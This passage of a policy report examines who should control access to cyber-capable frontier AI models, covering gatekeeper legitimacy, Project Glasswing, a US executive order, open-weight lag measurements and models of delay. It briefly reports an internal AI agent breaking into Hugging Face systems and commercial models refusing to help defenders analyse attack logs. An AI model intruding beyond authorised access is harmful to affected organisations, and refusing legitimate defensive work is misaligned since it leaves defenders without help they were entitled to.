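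Supporters of restriction have to show that the controllers can keep the weights from leaking for long enough to matter, and that the vetted defenders can do most of the work that the excluded ones would have done. They also need an inspector who can see the important evidence and revoke a licence. This is difficult for a model like the one in the hospital example, because many useful defenders are excluded, and strangers got into Mythos on its first day. It should be easier for a model whose main dangerous ability is designing pathogens, because few people outside specialised laboratories could use that ability to protect anyone.

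## Who chooses the trusted actors, and by what right

Suppose the company that built the hospital model controls access to it very well. Thieves never get the weights, no employee abuses their access, and the approved security teams repair nearly every flaw. The contractor at the rural clinic could still ask who gave the company the right to protect other people's patients before his. The company can't answer him by pointing to its good record, just as a surgeon can't answer a patient who never consented to an operation by pointing out that it succeeded.

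The contractor is asking about legitimacy, the right to make decisions for other people. Competence is the ability to make those decisions well, and an actor can have either without the other. For example, an elected board with faultless procedures might still approve the extortion gang by mistake.

### Freedom as non-domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom helps to explain the contractor's complaint. In *Republicanism* (1997) he discusses slaves whose master is kind and leaves them alone. Pettit thinks they obviously aren't free, because the master could start interfering whenever he liked and they have to keep him happy. Freedom, on this account, requires more than the absence of interference. Pettit says that one person dominates another when he has the power to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not he uses it, and he calls the absence of such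 power "freedom as non-domination".

Power is arbitrary in this sense, roughly, if the people subject to it have no control over how its holder uses it, even if that person is predictable and kind. A tax inspector may interfere in people's lives more than the kind master does, but laws, courts and elections limit what she can take. Pettit later proposed a "tough luck" test, under which citizens should be able to see a government decision they dislike as bad luck and not as a sign that somebody in power is hostile to them.

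On this view, a gatekeeper that behaves well still dominates people if nobody can stop it from behaving badly. This applies to a government agency as well as a company. It also applies to someone who publishes the weights of a model that can design pathogens, since this leaves strangers at the mercy of anybody who downloads it. Non-domination is therefore a reason to want some control over whoever makes the decision, and it doesn't particularly favour open weights.

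An AI company could reply that it owns its models and doesn't owe anyone access to them. A baker who refuses to serve a customer hardly dominates him if there is another bakery across the road. This is a good reply to most complaints about access, but it gets weaker as the alternatives disappear and the consequences of refusal get worse. A hospital is in a much worse position than the baker's customer if it can't get the best tool for finding its own security flaws and expects attackers to have something similar soon.

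Pettit didn't write these ideas for AI companies, but they suggest five tests for a gatekeeper:

- It publishes its rules, because applicants who don't know them can only try to please it.
- It gives reasons when it refuses, so that an applicant can tell a mistake from a grudge.
- An applicant can appeal to somebody else who has the power to reverse the decision.
- The people who decide do not profit from the answer.
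- The gatekeeper's powers lapse after a set time unless a legislature or other accountable body renews them.

Some details of how an agency tests a model for dangerous abilities probably have to stay secret, but a gatekeeper should still give anyone it refuses an explanation and a chance to appeal. The American government has to do both when it refuses an employee a security clearance, and its explanation must be as detailed as secrecy permits.

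### The companies' own lists

Anthropic became a gatekeeper of this kind in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners besides the company, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free usage.

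On 2 June Anthropic announced an expansion to about 150 more organisations, based in over 15 countries, with power, water and healthcare much better represented. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on the software of any of these organisations could be catastrophic, and for most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

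This is a sensible way to choose if only a few organisations can have the model, but it favours very large ones. The maker of widely used hospital software might qualify, but the clinic's contractor never would. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced tools, so its 200 or so partners were at most about one in a thousand of those defenders.

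Anthropic at least published a general criterion, but neither announcement mentioned a way for a rejected organisation to get reasons or appeal, or a date by which the company would stop choosing. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in some of its choices, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft were partners in the scheme and sold access to the model through their cloud services. Anthropic probably didn't pick them for that reason, since any list of critical software would include theirs, but outsiders had to trust the company on this.

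The best defence of Glasswing is that somebody had to act quickly. Anthropic had discovered the danger, and no public body had a procedure for dealing with it. Such an emergency can justify acting without a public mandate, but it would not justify Anthropic still deciding who gets access seven months later. Anthropic seemed to recognise this, and suggested that an independent body with public and private members might be best placed to run such work in the medium term.

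OpenAI drew up a much longer list. On 14 April it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model variant that refuses fewer requests from vetted security workers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that the company planned to extend its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams if they passed verification checks. OpenAI was relying less on limiting what its models would do and more on checking who was using them. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* still prohibits approved users from stealing data, making or deploying malicious software, and testing systems without authorisation.

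By Pettit's standard, an application procedure is clearly better than an invitation. The contractor can find out the conditions and meet them without knowing anybody at the company. OpenAI still writes those conditions and can change them, so he depends somewhat on its goodwill. But a rival programme helps him, because if one company turns him away he can try the other.

### Executive Order 14409

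The American government came close to having no formal role. President Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had telephoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly told Trump that the industry was worried "voluntary" review would become licensing.

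Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following procedure:

1. The director of the NSA decides, through a classified testing process, how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
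3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. A separate section directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". The order therefore provides for the contractor's clinic, but doesn't entitle it to anything.

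Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, although several press reports described the period as a delay before public release. The order doesn't define a trusted partner, limit how long partners may have the model to themselves, or guarantee that anyone else will ever get it. A law firm soon advised companies to approach the relevant agencies "proactively" in the hope of being chosen. Pettit would have predicted this, because people who don't know the rules have to win the favour of whoever decides.

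The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. This is standard wording in executive orders, but it means a hospital left off the list can't sue under the order.

The choice of the NSA is also awkward because the agency can benefit from knowing about software flaws before anyone else, as the EternalBlue case showed. The order calls for "appropriate" limits on how the government uses its early access, but leaves those limits to the framework that officials were to design with the developers.

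A voluntary scheme also does not cover anyone who stays out of it, as the Congressional Research Service told members of Congress in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It added that storing sensitive details about many models in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

### How voluntary the system was

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes what happened next. On 12 June Amazon told senior White House officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. The government then imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic found the rule so complicated to comply with that it withdrew both models for everyone.

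The government lifted the controls at the end of June, after weeks of negotiation. The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still carries notices of the suspension and the restored access, which at first covered only a set of American organisations.

OpenAI was next, announcing GPT-5.6 on 26 June as a limited preview for a few partners, at the government's request. It shared the partners' names with officials. Altman called this "bad news", because the company had planned to open the model to everyone. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch.

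CNBC reported on 17 July, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the White House had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models. One of its unnamed sources said developers would need explicit government approval for the partners they chose. A White House official denied that the government approved releases and said decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

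The official's statement may have been accurate about the June order, which gave the government no power to approve anything. But the Commerce Department could still impose export controls, and every developer had just seen it do so. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this made the scheme "voluntary" in name only. It is hard to prove that Anthropic's experience made OpenAI give way, but a company in OpenAI's position would have been foolish to ignore it.

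The government's motive for acting against Anthropic is equally unclear. The two had been in a legal and political fight since February, after a disagreement about military use of the company's models. A contributor to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubts that the jailbreak frightened officials and suspects that they wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank critical of the administration, accepts that the controls may have been legitimate and that another president might have imposed them.

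Without published rules or reasons, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. The decision therefore fails Pettit's "tough luck" test even if officials acted in good faith. In the think tank's hypothetical example of where this could lead, the government names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, leaves out its Democratic counterpart and tells nobody.

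Officials completed the framework on 1 August but did not publish it, and CBS News reported in September that it was still secret. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the arrangement as a "de facto AI model licensing system". Outsiders could not say for certain which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing those models with other governments.

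People outside the United States had even less say. The June controls applied to foreigners because of their nationality, including any who used the models to protect their own hospitals. An American licensing law with excellent procedures would help American applicants, but a British hospital would still have no say in the rules. The Stimson Center expects that countries in this position may turn to Chinese models.

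### Capture and the alternatives

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan argued that AI licensing could lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. They expected licensing to reduce competition and, like Howard, worried about a few companies' influence over what people say and believe. They thought those companies would also gain influence over the rules. Only licensed companies would have direct experience of the strongest models, so they could dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders.

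Even an honest licensing system can favour large companies because much of its cost is fixed. Suppose a review costs a developer $5 million. That is 0.01% of yearly revenue for a company with $50 billion, but half for a laboratory with $10 million. A regulator can reduce this effect with fee waivers and a threshold that exempts weaker models, but small laboratories need to know the threshold to benefit from it.

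The secret framework made this problem worse. According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), the White House showed it to selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that would know the details. Those companies could design their next models with the review in mind, while other developers had to guess what it involved.

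On 9 September more than 25 organisations, ranging from the Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that national security may justify withholding some parts. But the signatories wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public, and warned that sharing these only with the largest companies could lead to capture.

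Just Security describes a bargain in which the White House gets control over a valuable technology and the leading companies get protection from competitors, as long as they stay in its favour. This account seems to fit the events of 2026 better than simple regulatory capture does, since a regulator controlled by the industry would hardly have forced Anthropic to take its best products off the market for more than two weeks. The bargain is worse for small developers, but large ones also risk losing their protection if they fall out of favour.

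Supporters of public licensing can reply that the alternative, private discretion, is worse. Some models will be dangerous enough that nobody releases them to everyone at once, so somebody will have to choose who gets them. Without a law, that will be a company that answers mainly to its shareholders, or an official acting informally. A public authority can at least work in the open. As Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* notes, government reviews of drugs, vehicles and building projects involve some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or journalists can later examine.

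Frazier and Rozenshtein made a version of this argument in May, while the order was still in doubt. They admitted that helping to select trusted partners "hands officials a lever to pick winners and losers", but thought the security benefits were worth it. If the order was abandoned, they expected the government to get access through back channels, on terms that varied by case, and to overreact in a crisis.

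Trump then signed the order, and within two weeks his administration overreacted anyway. This supports Frazier and Rozenshtein's fear of government by improvisation, but not their hope that a voluntary order would help much. Their conclusion that stability would have to come from Congress was better founded.

Private discretion also has an advantage that the reply omits. When Anthropic and OpenAI run separate programmes, a contractor refused by one can still apply to the other. If the White House approves every developer's partners, a single official can shut the contractor out of every programme. One public gatekeeper is therefore better than several private ones only if it passes the tests that they fail. By October the United States had moved towards a single gatekeeper without publishing its rules or providing a clear right of appeal.

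Congress could correct this while still allowing restrictions. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but would require public disclosure and court review, and perhaps allow Congress to overrule the decision. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the hacking tests classified while publishing a simple measure of computing power or capability, so developers know whether to expect a review. Export rules for computer chips already work this way, with public limits on things like processor speed.

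Instead of licensing, Kapoor and Narayanan preferred to have a diverse group of academics, companies and non-profits develop and evaluate the most advanced systems. This would spread expertise more widely, but somebody would still have to decide which academics and non-profits got money and access.

### The tiers of November 2026

Anthropic meanwhile widened its own scheme in August by offering the abilities of Mythos 5 through security products that show the user only a finished result, such as a suggested repair. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), this is less risky than direct access because the user can't ask the model to write an attack. The products also make exclusion from direct access matter less, because the contractor may not care whether he can use the model directly if he can get its repairs.

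On 6 October the company expanded its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers, Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access, and moved Glasswing's members into the last. According to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards*, companies that use its programming interface or enterprise plan can apply for any tier. Individuals, including independent researchers, people who maintain open-source software and people who hunt for flaws in return for rewards, can apply for Defense Access.

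Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. They share the same underlying model. Fable is for general use and has safeguards that block or limit risky work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for vetted organisations, and biologists apply through a separate programme. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to check for misuse. It charges from $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a user sends and $40 per million that the model writes. Glasswing members were due to pay $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview after their free usage ran out.

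| Arrangement | Who could get access | Who chose | What the public could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, April to October | About 200 organisations by June, mostly with very widely used software | Anthropic | A general criterion |
| Trusted Access for Cyber, as planned in April | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams | OpenAI, after verification checks | The conditions of use |
| Executive Order 14409 and its framework | "Trusted partners", which the order does not define | Developers and the government together | The order, but not the framework as of 13 October |
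| Anthropic's tiers, from October | Organisations, and individuals for Defense Access | Anthropic | Who can apply for each tier |

These changes have helped the contractor. In April he could only hope that Anthropic had heard of his software supplier, but by November he could read the conditions and submit his own application. He still depends on a company that writes the rules, judges his application and profits from his business. Anthropic has therefore come much closer to passing the test of published rules than the test of independence.

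The company can also restrict general access again at its discretion. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The pause may well be the responsible choice, but people waiting for the next model had no more say in it than in the creation of Glasswing.

### Models that stay inside

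A pause on general release doesn't stop a developer from using a new model itself. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases.

Developers always have such models, because a new one needs weeks of further work before the public can use it. The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 the models known only to companies' staff were about two months ahead of the public ones. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use AI systems internally, says these systems may have different safeguards and permissions from those sold to customers. It also warns that competition to build the most capable AI first could lead companies to release less and use more themselves.

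Executive Order 14409 largely fails to cover the misuse of models that are never released. It counts the government's 30 days back from the date when a developer plans to give the model to trusted partners, and a developer who plans to keep the model has no such date. The company that built the hospital model could use it to search a competitor's network for flaws, or let a favoured government agency use it against foreign hospitals, without releasing it. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute likewise said that if the models that companies build and governments use under the secret framework had harmful abilities, "we wouldn't know".

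The people at risk in these cases never apply for access, so published criteria and a right of appeal can't help them. They need somebody with legal authority to enter the company, find out which models it is running and for whom, and report to a body that can stop it. The same inspector would need to be able to examine the government's own use, which would be difficult for an agency that works for the president.

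## Whom restriction delays, and for how long

The choice of trusted users for the hospital model, whoever makes it, matters only while everyone else lacks a comparable model. The extortion gang and the contractor at the rural clinic will probably both get one eventually. The restriction has worked if the gang has to wait a year and the hospitals install their repairs in that time. If the gang waits three months and the contractor waits two years, the restriction has mostly kept the model from the contractor rather than the gang.

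### What a release adds

The harm people do with a model is a poor measure of the harm its release causes, because some of them would have done the same harm without it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and others argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that an open model should be assessed by its marginal risk, which is the risk its release adds to that already posed by its substitutes.

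Suppose, with invented figures, that gangs break into 20 hospitals a year using tools already on the internet, and would break into 50 with the hospital model. Publishing the model then adds 30 break-ins a year, before subtracting any that defenders use it to prevent. If a rival is going to publish an equally good model in six months anyway, publishing now adds only 15 in total.

This is a sensible way to judge a single release, but it can mislead when many developers use it one after another. Suppose five companies publish models in turn, and each model allows six more break-ins a year than the one before. Every company can truthfully say that its own release added little, yet together they have added 30. The claim that a rival would have published anyway has the same weakness if the rival is making it too. A legislature considering a rule for all five companies should therefore compare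 what would happen with and without the rule, rather than assess each model separately.

Marginal risk also depends on the attacker. An intelligence agency with its own hackers may gain almost nothing from the hospital model, while a teenager who has never written an exploit may gain a great deal.

### The falling price of a fixed capability

A substitute usually appears because it becomes cheaper to make. Toner explains the problem by distinguishing two possible policy targets. A frontier target is the most capable models at the time. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as enough to help a novice hack the American power grid, and it does not change when newer models surpass it.

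Training the best model costs more every year, so a government can monitor the most advanced models by watching a few companies with enormous data centres. But once somebody has reached a given level of capability, the cost of reaching it again falls steeply. Toner writes that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Misuse mostly depends on fixed capabilities, since a model that can help somebody make smallpox is no less dangerous after a better one comes out. Keeping such a capability scarce therefore gets harder with time, as controlling uranium would if a bomb needed less of it every year.

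The cost falls because researchers find better training methods, chips improve, and later developers can copy what worked. Models of a given ability also get smaller. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, looked at more than 5,000 openly available models and found that the size needed to reach a fixed, modest score on a set of tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that developers may tune their models to do well on such tests. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier.

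Suppose the hospital model cost $100 million to train and the cost of matching it falls tenfold a year. (This rate is only an illustration, because Puri measured the size of models, not their training cost.) Matching it would cost $10 million after one year, $1 million after two and $100,000 after three. By then the licensing rule would apply to private individuals, as Bernardi and colleagues warned.

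Puri also estimated how much computing power AI would need to run disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and fake-image campaigns modelled on real ones. Ten older data-centre chips would be enough for any of them, and a buyer could get those on eBay for a few thousand dollars. Ordinary business work, such as transcribing calls to a customer service centre, needed more. A limit on computing power low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop that work. Helping to design a pathogen may need a much better model than these campaigns do, but the same trends would make that model cheaper too.

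Toner has heard people argue that the frontier matters for misuse because defenders with the newest model could beat attackers with an older one. She thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. It seems most promising for software whose maker can send out repairs automatically. But a rural clinic still has to install the fixes that a security company develops with a better model, and a vaccine designed in a day still has to be manufactured.

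### Using a barrier that will fail

Under Toner's concept of an adaptation buffer, a barrier that fails after nine months still provides nine months of warning. Much of the preparation during that time doesn't require AI, including planning how to restore services after a large cyberattack and researching drugs that work against many viruses.

Limited, targeted restrictions, which Toner supports, can lengthen the buffer by postponing wide availability. Seeing the capability coming sooner also lengthens it. Some AI companies run trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon. Six months' more warning from such a trial may help defenders as much as six months' more delay, without anyone losing access. Toner thought that models able to help novices make known pathogens were already clearly in sight when she wrote, and that the buffer for that ability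 had therefore begun.

She does not promise that the buffer will be long enough. She does not "particularly like our chances" if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic upheaval, international crises and perhaps a loss of control over AI itself. Even a single threat could cause huge damage if the buffer is very short or if the owners of power grids and water systems find it extremely hard to change their security practices. She also worries that somebody will discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any new release.

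That last possibility has some support. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe several ways to get more out of a model without retraining it. A user can let it work for longer, or run it many times and combine the answers. With one such method, a small open model performed about as well as o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. A user can also build a scaffold, software that gives a model tools and breaks a long task into steps. Once someone has worked out a good scaffold, anyone can copy it. A company that tests a model before publishing it can't anticipate all of these improvements, and it can't take the weights back after they are published.

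### How far behind the open models are

How long the buffer lasts depends partly on how soon an open-weight model matches a closed one. Several groups have measured that lag in 2026, using different methods.

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of general ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model and found when the best closed model had last been no better, allowing for statistical error. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one.

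Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, did a similar calculation on 3 December with another general index. He took each open model's score and looked for the first publicly available closed model that had reached it (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). The leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the leading American open model was Amazon's Ergo.

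*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. The institute also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* made a similar comparison for GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

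| Measurement | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability, averaged over the period | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability, best American open model | 177 days |

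The lag is months long on every measure, but it shows no clear trend. Epoch AI's average had risen from three months in its previous study, while the British figure for hacking had fallen.

The real lag may well be longer. Open models tend to do worse on tests with secret questions, perhaps because their developers focus more on the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of roughly 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. Companies also have closed models that they haven't released. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the lag could be shorter for a determined attacker who did.

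The lag also depends on which ability is measured. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July, the model was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure. But according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it was well behind the leading American models when British and American government institutes tested it on offensive hacking. GLM-5.2 shows the opposite pattern. CAISI, the American institute, found that its general ability was similar to that of a closed model from December 2025, but its hacking ability matched that of one from February 2026. A regulator who wants to know how long hospitals have to prepare needs to know the lag for hacking hospitals, which a general index can overstate or understate.

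A small gang may have to wait longer than these figures suggest, because it may not have the hardware to run a model it can download. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. But the gang could rent such hardware or use a company that hosts the model, and the prices are not much of an obstacle. AISI estimated that one long attack on its simulated networks cost about $85 with the closed models it tested, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

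### What lengthens or shortens the wait

Waiting for an open release is only one way to get a substitute for a restricted model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, also lists theft, leaks, independent development, buying access through an intermediary, and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Commey assumes that each route has a constant yearly rate of success and adds the rates together. Someone who tries three independent routes at once, each of which would take three years on average, needs one year on average. Closing one route completely lengthens that to a year and a half, so a barrier can work perfectly and still add only a few months.

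Distillation shortens the wait because the copier doesn't have to discover everything again, but it may copy some abilities better than others. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. If the American models refuse to write exploits, their answers contain fewer exploits to learn from. If that explanation is right, refusals do some good even when the copier's own model refuses nothing.

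Theft ends the delay more abruptly. If a thief posts the weights online, everyone gets access on the same day, including the contractor at the clinic. Defenders are worse off if the thief keeps the weights to himself, because they may not know that the delay has ended for him.

Governments can also try to make substitutes harder to train. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing export restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that chips now need a licence if they go into data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule also requires licences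 for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies there. It came into force on 19 November, so it is too early to see any effect on the lag.

The rule could slow the training of new Chinese models, but as Commey points out about chip controls in general, it can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. Raschka's figures also suggest that if every Chinese laboratory stopped publishing, the best American open model would still be only about six months behind, compared with three for the best Chinese one. To lengthen the lag much further, the government would have to restrict American releases as well.

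### The attackers' wait and the defenders' wait

So far this report has treated the lag as the same for everybody, but the case for restriction depends on who has to wait. Commey divides the people waiting into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as a foreign intelligence service or a well-organised gang, have several ways to get a substitute. Defenders, such as the clinic's contractor, mostly can't steal a model or build their own. Opportunistic attackers have few skills and little money, and use whatever is easy to get.

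Suppose sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute at a rate of λS per year and defenders at λD. If the rates are constant, the average wait is one divided by the rate. Commey's example uses assumed rather than measured values of λS = 0.95 and λD = 0.70, so attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43.

To compare the two waits, Commey counts each year of access but gives later years less weight, using a discount rate ρ of 0.35. Somebody who gets the model at once and keeps it forever has 1/ρ, or about 2.86, discounted years of access. Somebody who gets a substitute at time T has e^(−ρT)/ρ. Averaged over all the possible waiting times, this comes to λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)). Subtracting it from 1/ρ gives the cost of being made to wait:

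discounted years lost = 1/(λ + ρ)

The attackers therefore lose 1/1.30, or about 0.77 discounted years, and the defenders lose 1/1.05, or about 0.95. Since whoever has the higher rate loses less, restriction gives sophisticated attackers an access advantage exactly when λS is greater than λD. This is nearly true by definition, and Commey calls the results elementary. Comparing the two rates is still useful for judging any proposal, because people who defend a restriction usually say how long it will delay the gang but seldom how long it will delay the clinic.

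However, the result does not show that the developer should publish the model. Attackers get a substitute before defenders do, but restriction still delays them by 0.77 years, and publication would remove that delay. Suppose that a year of access lets attackers do twice as much harm as it lets defenders prevent. Restriction then prevents about 1.54 units of harm and stops defenders from preventing about 0.95, so it is worthwhile. With these rates, restriction is better whenever a year of access lets attackers do more than about 1.24 times as much harm as it lets defenders prevent.

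This leaves out opportunists who would never find a substitute. Restriction delays them for the full 2.86 years, and publication would remove that delay entirely. A restriction that barely hinders an intelligence service may therefore still be worth having if it stops bored teenagers and petty criminals, provided that there are enough of them and that the model would make them dangerous. Commey counts the inability to recall the weights as a separate drawback of publication.

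Restriction does not necessarily help just because it delays some attackers. If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, keeping this one from the public does not reduce the state's abilities, and it takes a tool away from the people the state might attack. The restriction then has to be justified entirely by the other attackers it stops.

An incident in July 2026 shows how restriction can delay defenders. An AI agent broke into parts of the computer systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to one of its own internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Commey recounts that Hugging Face's staff wanted AI to help them reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial models, which refused because the records were full of real attack commands. The staff then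 completed the reconstruction with GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own machines.

Restriction did hinder the defenders, but only modestly, because they had a substitute ready. GLM-5.2 was good enough to read records of an attack, though it might not have found the hospital software's flaws before a gang with a better model did. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted open model in reserve.

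### The chance of finishing first

Giving selected defenders a head start and publishing afterwards can combine the advantages of both policies, but only if the defenders install their repairs in time.

Commey's formula for this can be derived in a few steps. Let μ be the rate at which selected defenders complete their protection, so that they need 1/μ years on average. Let τ be the length of the head start in years. The chance that they finish in a short interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt) dt. The chance that sophisticated attackers still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λS t). If the two are independent, multiplying them gives the chance that the defenders finish just then and finish first. Adding this up from the start of the window to its end gives:

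chance of success = μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

The first part is the chance that the defenders would win a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that somebody finishes before the window closes.

In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), attackers need three months (λS = 4) and the window lasts a year. The defenders' chance of success is about 0.11, and even an endless window would barely improve it. The table applies the formula to other cases. Those with a substitute after about a year use λS = 0.95, and those in which defenders need five months use μ = 2.5. Both values come from Commey's examples.

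| Defenders' average time to finish | Attackers' average time to a substitute | Head start | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 months | 1 year | 0.11 |
| 2 years | about 1 year | 1 year | 0.26 |
| 2 years | about 1 year | 2 years | 0.33 |
| 1 year | about 1 year | 1 year | 0.44 |
| about 5 months | about 1 year | 6 months | 0.60 |
| about 5 months | about 1 year | 1 year | 0.70 |

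For slow defenders, halving the time to install repairs raises the chance from 0.26 to 0.44, while doubling the head start raises it only to 0.33. A government that wants hospitals to benefit from a head start might therefore do better to pay for technicians than to argue with the developer for a longer delay.

The formula describes one typical defender. Even if 1,000 hospitals each had a 0.70 chance of being protected in time, about 300 would on average still be exposed when the attackers or the public got the model. That might be good enough against extortion, but not for a power grid where one weak station endangers the rest.

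### The simulation and its assumptions

Commey then compares four policies in a fuller model: controlled access, a head start for defenders before publication (the "defender-first window"), immediate publication of the weights with safeguards that users can remove, and immediate publication with minimal restrictions. The model includes harm from both kinds of attacker, protection by defenders, general benefits such as privacy and competition, and the permanent downside of publication.

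Nobody knows the true values of the model's 13 inputs, so Commey ran it with 2,048 combinations of them, spread evenly over chosen ranges. Safeguarded open weights came out best in 43.6 per cent of the runs, the defender-first window in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 per cent.

The 43.6 per cent is a share of the settings tested, not the probability that developers should publish with safeguards. It depends on ranges that Commey chose to illustrate the competing arguments and did not estimate from data. Altering only those ranges changed the results. With narrower ranges, controlled access was best in only 7.7 per cent of the settings, and with wider ones it was best in 32.3 per cent, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4 per cent.

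Controlled access won 25.3 per cent of the settings in which sophisticated attackers found substitutes most slowly relative to defenders, and 12.9 per cent of those in which they found them fastest. The amount of opportunistic misuse made a bigger difference. Controlled access won only 2.5 per cent of the settings with the least of it and 38.2 per cent of those with the most. So the common argument that serious attackers will get the model anyway, even if correct, is less decisive than its supporters tend to think, because they also need to show that casual attackers would do little harm.

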